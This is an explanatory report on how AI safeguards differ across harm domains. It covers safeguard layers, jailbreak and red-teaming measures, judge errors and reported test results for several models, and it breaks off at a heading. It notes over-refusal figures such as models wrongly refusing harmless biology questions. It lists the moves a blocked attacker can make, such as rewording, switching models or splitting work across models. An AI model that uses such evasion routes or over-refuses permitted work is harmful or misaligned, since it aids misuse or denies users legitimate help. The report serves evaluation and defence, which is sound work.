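# Uneven AI safeguards across harm domains and where attackers go next

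## Safeguards, harm domains and the ways an attacker can move

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes an AI model whose safeguards took government testers about five hours to defeat for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Should the model's safeguards as a whole be judged by the ten-minute figure?

Whether a weak safeguard in one harm domain undermines strong safeguards in another depends on what attackers want and where they go after a refusal. A house with a steel front door and an open window is only as secure as the window, because both lead to the same rooms. Security writers call this the weakest-link principle. It's less clear that the principle applies to an AI model, since extracting a fraud script in ten minutes brings someone no closer to growing a pathogen. It may apply to someone who wants to hurt people and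 doesn't much mind how, or to someone who can take the biology question to another company's model.

The problem exists because the leading AI models are general-purpose. The same model can write code, explain a blood test and answer questions about virology, and people can use some of that knowledge to do harm. Most large developers have therefore published policies on severe misuse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies.

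### What a request meets on its way

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, covers the main types. They are easiest to follow in the order they apply to a request, though that order differs between developers and some safeguards run at the same time.

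The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can restore the missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation or training the model further, and that the model may also piece it together from harmless sources.

Developers can also verify users' identities and reserve some abilities for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

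Once a user has access, their request usually goes through a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous content, and then to the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. A classifier may also check the answer as the model produces it. Systems respond differently when a classifier flags something. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so the user still gets an answer but a less capable one.

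The last layer works after the conversation ends. For its Astra model, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, then classifiers, then "offline detection and threat disruption", which means searching past use for signs of abuse and acting against the people behind it. OpenAI also gives accounts it considers higher-risk a stricter model that refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. All these layers become less effective as attackers learn, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* adds a category of maintenance safeguards, meant to keep the others effective over time.

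A question about a virus and a question about fraud can pass through quite different defences on the same model. Refusal training can cover any topic, but a developer may build a classifier for only one. The UK AI Security Institute points out that this leaves other kinds of request much more accessible.

Classifiers must also handle dual-use requests, in which the same words can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anyone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, and people developing a bioweapon would ask some of the same questions. Anthropic deals with this partly by blocking some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin.

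### Harm domains

A harm domain is a class of misuse that a developer or tester treats as one unit, with its own policy or tests. Developers have not agreed on a single list of domains. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has three misuse domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN), cyberattack, and harmful manipulation. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has those three plus loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, and states that the domains may overlap. OpenAI uses two different lists. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, has the same four domains as xAI's document, while its *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

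Testers divide harms into narrower domains. *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation FAR.AI, scored chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats as five separate domains. Developers sometimes divide a single domain too. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, each with its own response.

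Conclusions depend on how harms are divided into domains. A person who switches from a biological agent to a chemical one changes domain under FAR.AI's categories but not under Google's. A broad domain can also hide a gap. OpenAI states that within CBRN it builds safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats, so a reassuring result for CBRN may be weak evidence about safeguards against radiological and nuclear threats.

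Many familiar harms appear on none of these lists, because the lists are for catastrophes. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Most fraud and harassment falls far below that, but both are still harm domains, and an attacker looking for an easy target won't care whether a framework lists them.

### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and uplift

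A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which mostly get the model to answer requests that the company was blocking out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of such behaviours.

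A universal jailbreak is a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's testing, Davies compares it to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information. Reuse matters because a serious project takes many questions, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will make slow progress. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of their five domains, so a universal jailbreak may still fail in the other four.

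Red-teaming means deliberately attacking one's own or a partner's system to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Red teams can test one layer at a time, which shows where a weakness lies, or the whole system, which is closer to what an attacker would face. They usually report either an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that draw a harmful response, or a cost to jailbreak, which is the expected money or expert time needed to find one working universal jailbreak.

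Neither number measures harm, which also depends on uplift, or how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success over the best available alternative. An episode from June 2026 shows the difference. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. But every other model Anthropic tried on the exploit task could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The jailbreak therefore worked but provided almost no uplift. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, though outsiders could repeat the comparison with other models.

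### Hosted and open-weight models

Most of these layers depend on the model being hosted, meaning that it runs on computers the developer controls. The developer sees each request, can close an account and can repair a weakness the day someone reports it.

Developers lose nearly all of these safeguards when they release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals, users can disable the monitoring, and the developer can't patch copies that other people hold. Filtering the training data is the exception, because knowledge the model never acquired is also missing from every copy. The institute sees early evidence that filtering can work, but considers it unclear how precisely it can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. Some hosted models fall in between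 because the developer lets customers train them further, which can also introduce weaknesses.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in ability. The web edition of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at four to eight months in late 2025.

### The moves open to a blocked attacker

An attacker who meets a refusal can do any of the following, and can combine them.

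1. Reword the request. Someone whose question about a pathogen drew a refusal asks it again as a vaccine researcher might.
2. Switch to another harm domain. Someone who planned to attack a crowd with a toxin asks about explosives.
3. Switch to another model. The same question goes to a competitor's chatbot.
4. Switch to an open-weight model. The attacker downloads a model from which someone has already removed the refusals.
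5. Split the work between models. A capable, well-guarded model does the innocent-looking parts of a project, and a weaker, unguarded one does the rest.
6. Wait. The attacker shelves the plan until a model of the same ability appears without the safeguards.
7. Give up. The attacker drops the plan, or at least drops AI and goes back to books and search engines.

Jailbreak tests mostly measure the effort behind an attacker's first move, which is to keep asking the same model about the same subject. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors already know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and a jailbreak is a more elaborate way of asking again. The institute's five hours is therefore the time an expert spends on the first move. The ten minutes is the time for the second move, switching to a different kind of harm, and it matters only for attackers who would accept that switch.

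The third move, which Timm and colleagues worry about most, is for terrorists refused by one model to "shop around" for another. They inferred this from how unevenly models performed in tests and did not observe anybody doing it. The inference is natural, though, and Google accepts the logic in its own policy, where it acknowledges that its safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

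Splitting the work poses a different problem for defenders, because each request may look harmless by itself. OpenAI has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations, which should help when all the pieces pass through OpenAI but can't help with pieces sent elsewhere.

Safeguards are partly meant to make attackers wait. The cost of building a model of any given ability has fallen quickly, so the UK AI Security Institute doubts that anyone can keep every capable model guarded forever. Strong defences on the best models still give governments and companies time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". Attackers who carry on without AI lose the uplift it would have given them. If that uplift was small, the safeguard did little to hinder them.

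Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked offender commits the harm elsewhere, at another time, in another way or as another kind of offence. Moves two to six are all versions of this. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, when harm also decreases in places or categories that nobody gave extra protection. AI safeguards could produce that as well. For example, if a developer closes an account over questions about pathogens, the same person can no longer use that account for fraud.

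### The choice a developer faces

Few people can find a universal jailbreak in a well-defended model or build a classifier that stops one. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff off their work on other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers on its safeguards. A developer with limited expert time has to choose which harm domains to test and which to strengthen.

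Suppose a company has 200 expert hours to spend on the model with the five-hour and ten-minute results. Putting them all into biology might raise the jailbreak time there from five hours to ten, while putting them into the neglected domains might raise it from ten minutes to two hours, a much larger proportional improvement. Which choice prevents more harm depends on how bad a success would be in each domain, how many people are trying, and how much uplift the model gives them. It also depends on how many of the people it stops would then make one of the other moves, which the jailbreak times don't measure.

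## Measuring protection in each harm domain on one scale

A company needs to compare how well its safeguards work in each harm domain before it can sensibly divide 200 expert hours between the domains. Testers measure attack success rate, expert time to a universal jailbreak, the number of universal jailbreaks found, and the dollar cost of finding one. All four depend partly on how the testers worked, so a gap between two domains' results can come from the safeguards or from the testing.

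### What the usual measures hide

Attack success rate is easy to collect, but it rises with the number of tries each request gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if a request draws a harmful response 1% of the time, someone who sends it 392 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one. The developers of one published attack gave it 392 tries per request and reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for a rival method that they scored on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to a model that had come out among the safest in an earlier comparison. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. So a biology result based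 on one try and a fraud result based on the best of fifty shouldn't be placed on the same scale.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak that draws answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. This is closer to an attacker's real problem because it includes the time spent devising the attack. But the result also depends on what other people have already published. The institute tested the biological safeguards of two systems released six months apart. It needed ten minutes for the older system, where a publicly known weakness still worked, and over seven hours for the newer one, where its experts had to develop a new jailbreak.

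The time a single search takes also depends partly on luck. If experts had the same chance of success in every minute, two equally protected domains would show a gap as large as five hours against ten minutes about 6% of the time, and a threefold gap about half the time. The institute has often found jailbreaks much easier outside biology, so luck is a poor explanation for the general pattern, but it could easily explain a modest gap between two domains tested once each.

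Counting universal jailbreaks gives more data, but the count depends heavily on which combinations of techniques the testers try. When Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on Grok 4.5, 63 (6%) were universal in at least one domain. When an experienced red-teamer picked 500 combinations by hand, 385 (77%) met that standard on the same model.

None of these measures captures uplift, and the UK AI Security Institute cautions that answers obtained through a jailbreak could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

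### From a count to a dollar cost

A cost estimate turns the count into something closer to an attacker's budget. Call each combination of techniques a candidate, and suppose an attacker tests candidates in random order until one turns out to be universal. Then:

expected cost = cost of testing one candidate ÷ share of candidates that are universal

If testing a candidate costs $2 and 3 in 1,000 are universal, the attacker will test about 333 on average to find one and spend about $667. Because that share is based on only three successes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, so the expected cost could be from roughly $230 to $3,200.

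The estimate covers only the cost of queries. It leaves out the attacker's time and the accounts a developer might close along the way. It also assumes that the attacker already has the testers' tools, so Timm and colleagues treat their dollar figures as a relative comparison for attackers who lack those tools. The estimate rises with the developer's prices, so a company that doubled its charge per query would appear to have doubled its protection. Comparing domains within one model largely avoids that problem.

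### What finding nothing proves

When a search finds no universal jailbreak, the formula divides by zero, but the tester can still put an upper bound on how common universal jailbreaks are. Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate after n independent failures is about 3/n, or 0.2% after 1,500 failures. If the true share were 0.2%, a search of 1,500 candidates would miss every universal jailbreak about 5% of the time. At $2 per candidate, a share of at most 0.2% means an expected cost of at least $1,000 to find one.

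That bound grows with the number of candidates tested, even if the model stays the same.

| Candidates tested, none universal | Tester's spending | Upper bound on the share | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $300 | 2% | >$100 |
| 1,500 | $3,000 | 0.2% | >$1,000 |
| 15,000 | $30,000 | 0.02% | >$10,000 |

In every row, the reported cost is a third of what the tester spent, so a figure of the form ">$X" partly reflects the tester's budget. Timm and colleagues give the same figure, >$14,200, for every combination of model and domain in which they found nothing. Biology on Grok 4.5 and biology on Claude Fable 5 both have this figure, but they aren't necessarily equally hard to break.

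Timm and colleagues also write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much. This claim is too strong, because the calculation bounds the average cost and some lucky attackers will spend less. Someone searching at random has about a 10% chance of succeeding by the time they have spent a tenth of the average. The bound also applies only to the kind of candidates in the pool, which excluded methods that adapt to the target's responses. Those methods cost more to run but can work particularly well against the most robust models.

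The rule of three assumes independent trials, but candidates built from the same few ideas tend to fail together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar trials and ρ is the correlation within a group. Timm and colleagues built their 1,500 candidates around 23 core strategies, or about 65 candidates for each. If ρ were only 0.1, those 1,500 candidates would carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the lower bound in the $2 example would fall from $1,000 to about $135. Kaur considers using the reduced number in the rule of three a rough approximation, but any positive correlation lowers the bound.

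According to Kaur, an expert red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has completed one trial. If that campaign fails, the true success rate could still be as high as 95%, by the same logic as the rule of three.

A failed campaign can still be good evidence that a model's safeguards are strong if the team usually succeeds against weak safeguards and usually fails against strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, one failure by a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones is nine-to-one evidence that the model is acceptable. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 1.5 to one. Testers can estimate a team's success rate against unsafe models by having it attack a model they know to be vulnerable, but Kaur says developers almost never report this check.

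### Screening, near-duplicates and changed assumptions

The full estimate by Timm and colleagues adds a more careful attacker to the simple formula. Running every candidate on a long list of requests would waste money because most candidates fail, so the attacker first tries each one on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, which is usually enough to tell a candidate that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. If one candidate in twenty passes the first test, the average number of requests per candidate falls from 103 to about 13.

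Screening lowers the cost by different amounts in different domains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the estimates are:

| Harm domain | Attacker who screens | Attacker who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $307 | $3,300 |
| Explosives | $316 | $1,900 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $393 | $2,800 |
| Cyber | $581 | $6,200 |

Which domain is easiest to break depends on whether we assume the attacker screens. It is the chemical domain if the attacker does, and explosives if not.

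Timm and colleagues also correct for near-duplicates, since ten working jailbreaks may exploit ten separate weaknesses or the same one in slightly different ways. They measure how many techniques each pair of candidates shares, ignoring techniques common to all candidates, and raise the cost as the overlap grows. In the $667 example, the correction would double the cost to about $1,330 if each pair of the three successful candidates shared half its techniques, and triple it to $2,000 if all three were identical.

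It's hard to see why similarity between jailbreaks should raise the cost for this attacker. Someone drawing candidates at random from a fixed pool reaches a success just as quickly whether or not the successes resemble each other. Similarity does make the estimate less certain, and it matters to the developer, who could remove all three jailbreaks by repairing one weakness. The corrected figure may therefore be more useful for judging how much repair work remains than for estimating the attacker's cost.

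Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with different screening sizes, pass marks and confirmation requirements to see how much these choices mattered. The ranking of models never changed, but the dollar figures varied widely. Gemini's median ranged from $285 to $3,300 depending on the number of screening requests. Each figure is a median over the five domains, so the analysis supports the ranking of models but doesn't test the ranking of domains, which can change, as Gemini's results show.

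### Judges make different mistakes in different domains

Every measure so far depends on deciding whether a response was harmful. In large tests, an automated judge usually decides, and it is often another AI model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. Their precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful, ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. Their recall, the share of harmful responses they flagged, ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. These figures imply that the four judges would report attack success rates from about 3% to about 53% for the same responses, compared with about 45% based on the human labels. The three judges with lower recall were small general-purpose models with untuned instructions, so a careful tester should do better.

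The main problem in comparing domains is that judges' errors cluster by subject. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to identical responses. Agreement with a human annotator ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 520 responses from one model, the attack success rate was 5.0% according to the annotator, 1.9% according to a classifier from the HarmBench project, and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes, including 14 responses to misinformation requests. The moderation tool wrongly flagged 34 responses, nearly all of which were refusals, mostly to help make bombs or other weapons. A company using the classifier would overestimate its misinformation safeguards, while one using the moderation tool could start trying to fix weapons safeguards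 that had worked.

A good score on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The HarmBench classifier missed under 3% of harmful responses in Gao's test, which used data collected to validate that classifier. In the test by Wan and colleagues, it missed 21 of 48. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) treats such failures as systematic when the attack, model or data changes.

Timm and colleagues checked their automated judging against 600 human labels and published the error rates for each domain. The last column below applies those rates to a jailbreak with a true success rate of 90%.

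| Harm domain | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successful attacks missed | Measured rate if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Explosives | 1% | 27% | 66% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2% | 23% | 70% |
| Chemical | 8% | 19% | 74% |
| Cyber | 0% | 11% | 80% |

Only the cyber jailbreak would pass Timm and colleagues' 75% threshold and count as universal. In biology, even a jailbreak that worked every time would measure at 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly in practice, since the same study counted ten universal biological jailbreaks in an earlier version of Grok. The error rates are also uncertain because only 42 to 60 successful attacks were labelled per domain. Still, the judging probably makes biology look somewhat safer than it is relative to cyber. Timm and colleagues say judge errors don't affect their comparison of models,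 and the two models they could check did have similar miss rates, 23% and 25%. But the miss rate varies threefold between domains, so the same can't be said for comparisons between domains.

Testers who know a judge's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

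Sensitivity is recall, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. With the error rates above, a measured rate of 20% is corrected to 30% in biology and 17% in the chemical domain. The correction needs human labels from every domain, and it can't compensate for a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For the weakest judge in Gao's test, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate would move the corrected rate by about 19 points.

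Some judge models also refuse to assess responses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), the judge declined to assess 240 of 8,003 responses to attacks, and a second model found that 167 of the 240 were successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 points for most of the defences tested. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, the judge declined to assess 34 of 800 responses, which then had to be labelled by hand. A judge with especially strict training on biology would probably refuse most often there, which would make a well-defended domain look even better defended.

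### Some requests are easier than others

The choice of requests can affect measured protection as much as the safeguards do. In their main experiment, on an older open-weight model, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the choice of request explained 69% of the variation in attack success, before they took the defence into account. A tester who picks milder requests for one domain will therefore measure weaker protection there.

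Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the requests succeeded with no jailbreak. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

Timm and colleagues took more care, having two outside experts rate each of their more technical requests. But the experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where many procedures also have industrial or educational uses. Those requests may be closer to legitimate ones, which could help explain why those two domains were the easiest to break on Gemini. However, the models refused nearly all the requests in both domains when they were sent without a jailbreak. The refusals show that the models treated these requests as harmful, but not that the requests were as hard to unlock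 as the biology ones.

It isn't clear what it would mean for a question about a pathogen and a question about fraud to be equally difficult. A tester can avoid part of this problem by keeping each domain's requests fixed and tracking how that domain's score changes when the safeguards change.

### Why the weakest domain looks weaker than it is

Even with perfect judges and matched requests, picking out the worst result introduces a bias. Suppose a company makes 100 attempts in each of ten domains, and the true success rate is 5% in all of them. On average, the worst domain will show a rate of about 8.6% and the best about 2%. In a quarter of such tests, the worst will show 10% or more, at least twice the true rate. The company would see a fourfold gap between equally protected domains and might assign its red team to investigate it.

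*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the usual summaries of how model accuracy differs across groups of people, including the gap between the best and worst group, exaggerate the real differences on average. The exaggeration is greater when groups are small. Similarly, a harm domain tested with 25 attempts has twice the sampling error of one tested with 100, so it is more likely to rank first or last.

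On average, the observed variance between groups is the true variance plus the variance due to sampling, so their remedy subtracts the sampling part to estimate the true variance. In the ten-domain example, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If the measured rates vary by no more than that, the company has little reason to call any domain the weakest.

The simplest correction is to retest the worst domain on fresh requests and report only the new result. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that choosing an option and evaluating it on the same data favours options whose random errors happened to make them more likely to be chosen. In the example, the retest would average 5%. However, a retest corrects only for random error, so if the judge makes more mistakes in that domain, it will make them again.

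When a retest is too expensive, the tester can shrink each estimate towards the overall average. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use a version of this at Meta for online experiments, where the bias likewise grows with sampling noise. In its basic form, the tester keeps only a fraction of each domain's distance from the average:

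fraction kept = true variance between domains ÷ (true variance between domains + sampling variance)

Suppose the average is 5%, the worst domain measures 9%, and the domains' true values have a standard deviation of 2 points. The fraction is then 4 ÷ (4 + 4.75), or about 0.46, and the worst domain's estimate falls to about 6.8%. If the true values were all the same, the fraction would be zero and every estimate would be 5%.

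Shrinkage can also hide a real weakness. If a developer never built a classifier for a domain, that domain's true protection may be far from the average, and shrinkage would pull its estimate towards those of the well-defended domains. *SureMap* (2024), on estimating error rates for many groups at once, describes the same trade-off: an overall average is biased unless all groups are equal, but it can still be more accurate than separate estimates when data are scarce. A company with reason to suspect that a domain is far from the average should retest it.

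## What tests have found in different harm domains

In most tests of recent models from the leading developers, biology is better protected than other harm domains. The weakest domain differs from test to test and can change with the model's version or the kind of attack.

The clearest evidence of a gap inside one model comes from a UK AI Security Institute test. Davies, whose team ran it, said that breaking the model's safeguards took five hours for "in scope" biological requests, which he called a narrow category, and ten minutes for other harmful categories taken together. So the biology safeguards were much harder to break than those in at least some other domains, but the test doesn't show whether fraud, cyberattack and explosives were equally easy. Davies didn't name the model, and he described his team's time as a rough metric.

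Biological safeguards also seem to have improved faster than the rest. The time the UK AI Security Institute needed to break them rose about 40-fold, from ten minutes to over seven hours, between two models it tested six months apart, partly because the older model had a publicly known weakness. The institute describes progress outside biology as much more limited. Davies reports a time of ten minutes for other harms, the same as for biology on the older model, so those domains may have gained little from the newer safeguards. All these times are for specialists, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

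Protection can also be uneven within a domain. The institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in categories with safeguards. An attacker who needs one of those answers gets it immediately, even if an expert would need five hours to find a universal jailbreak for the domain.

### Cybersecurity

The institute's 2026 results show that experts can still break cyber safeguards within hours. The institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from testing how well the final version worked.

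Before GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, the institute reported jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds of testing, and OpenAI tried to fix them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability, and some worked for long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI had worked to block each reported jailbreak by launch, but the institute expected to find similar ones with further testing.

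The six hours for cyber on GPT-5.5 and the five hours for biology on Davies's unnamed model don't show that the two domains are now equally protected. The models differ, and Davies points out that his team's attacks become more sophisticated whenever defenders make progress, so six hours in 2026 may reflect a stronger safeguard than six hours in 2025. The testers of GPT-5.6 could also see the monitoring system's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and how classifiers labelled their requests, none of which real attackers can see. OpenAI's summary of the institute's testing covers only cyber, so it can't be used to compare cyber with biology on the same model.

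In OpenAI's own tests, its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of high-risk cyber examples, so the share it missed was nearly four times as large in cyber. The company built both sets to be difficult, partly from borderline cases, and the cyber set may have been harder. Still, the gap is in the same direction as the institute's earlier timings.

One layer of protection in biology, the model itself, became slightly weaker. Without the monitoring system, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family, responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. But it wrongly refused fewer harmless biology questions, 1.1% compared with 8.3%. OpenAI seems to have given up a little safety in the model for a large gain in usefulness, while relying on other layers to catch harmful responses the model fails to prevent.

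OpenAI's automated red-teaming produced more favourable results for cyber, but on a narrower question. The company used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, about the same as without the jailbreak (83.6%). With the safeguards running, it solved 10.0%, and after further fixes it solved none. That final result covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about. Since the UK institute kept finding others, fixing a known jailbreak is weak evidence of how long the next search will take.

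Cyber protection can improve quickly between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement probably extended beyond cyber, since OpenAI also describes Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks it to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did better on cyber than on some more familiar harms. Anthropic concluded that breaking their cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. But it also found that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it had room to improve on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating the instructions the model receives on claude.ai. Those instructions don't automatically apply when another company builds the model into its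 own product.

A single cyber score can also hide differences in what a developer chooses to permit. Anthropic allows users at all access levels to search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, a technique more typical of attackers. A test of mostly source-code requests would make Opus 5's cyber protection look weak even if the model behaved as Anthropic intended.

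### Ten harm domains in three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides a much finer breakdown, dividing 7,826 harmful requests into ten domains and 55 narrower categories. Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with the same set of requests. An open-weight model with its refusals removed generated the attacks.

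Franco tested all three models with two kinds of attack. A repeated attack uses the target's replies to improve its next attempt, while a one-shot attack rewords the request once, without feedback. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the reply harmful. The table combines the published counts for both attacks.

| Harm domain | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
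|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.21% | 1.72% | 13.52% |
| Sexual, violent and culturally offensive content | 5.49% | 2.98% | 9.50% |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 5.47% | 4.40% | 12.60% |
| Physical safety | 4.16% | 2.11% | 8.10% |
| Advice and manipulation | 3.77% | 3.26% | 9.51% |
| Information and politics | 3.46% | 3.84% | 7.21% |
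| Privacy | 2.98% | 0.60% | 1.09% |
| Intellectual property | 2.14% | 0.49% | 5.10% |
| All requests | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Biology isn't one of the ten domains, so the study can't show whether it is better protected than the rest. What it does show is how little one model's weaknesses reveal about another's, even when the same company made both. Cybersecurity was the second-weakest domain on Opus 4.8 and the strongest on Fable 5. Fable 5 had the lowest rate in eight of the ten domains. (Franco says nine, but the counts put Opus 4.8 slightly ahead on information and politics.)

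The narrower categories differ even more. Opus 4.8 did worst on technical requests, with success rates of 26.7% for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for writing exploits. Both rates were at or near zero on the Fable models. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 was the safest model overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

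The 45.6% figure for psychological manipulation is exaggerated because it was picked out as the highest of 165 results, as the previous section explains, but chance alone can't explain a figure that high. Even if the category had just 28 requests, like the smallest one, the margin of error would be only about 13 percentage points either way.

#### What changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 was a minor update to Fable 5, but the overall attack success rate against it was three times as high. The combined success rate of the attacks hardly changed in child safety and rose in all nine other domains. Franco credits the update with improving child safety because the repeated attack's success rate there fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. But the update seems to have weakened child safety against the one-shot attack, which succeeded once in 747 attempts against Fable 5 and 34 times against Fable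 5.1.

Anthropic's own tests partly support this. Mythos 5.1, the less restricted form of the same model, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Franco's results also worsened more for the one-shot attack (from 0.42% to 7.63%) than for the repeated attack (from 5.02% to 8.75%). However, "somewhat more often" suggests a much smaller difference than Franco's 18-fold increase, and the two sets of tests aren't the same.

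Part of the increase could come from a change in the attacker model. Franco used one model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then a newer one against Fable 5.1 some months later. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates by a similar factor for both kinds of attack, which didn't happen. That argument isn't very convincing. A one-shot attack can't retry, so it may depend much more on how well the attacker model writes, and a model that writes better could raise the one-shot success rate far more than the rate for repeated attacks.

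The improvement in child safety under the repeated attack is better evidence, since a stronger attacker shouldn't make the target look safer. However, Franco also changed the screening model that chose which replies from that attack went to the five judges. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the replies flagged for Fable 5.1, up from 59.9% for Fable 5, which suggests that the new screening model was stricter and may have missed more successful attacks. Franco is more certain of the direction of the overall change than of its size, and hasn't rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 avoids this problem. Comparisons between domains on Fable 5.1 mostly avoid it too, because every domain faced the same attacker.

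#### Declining to answer

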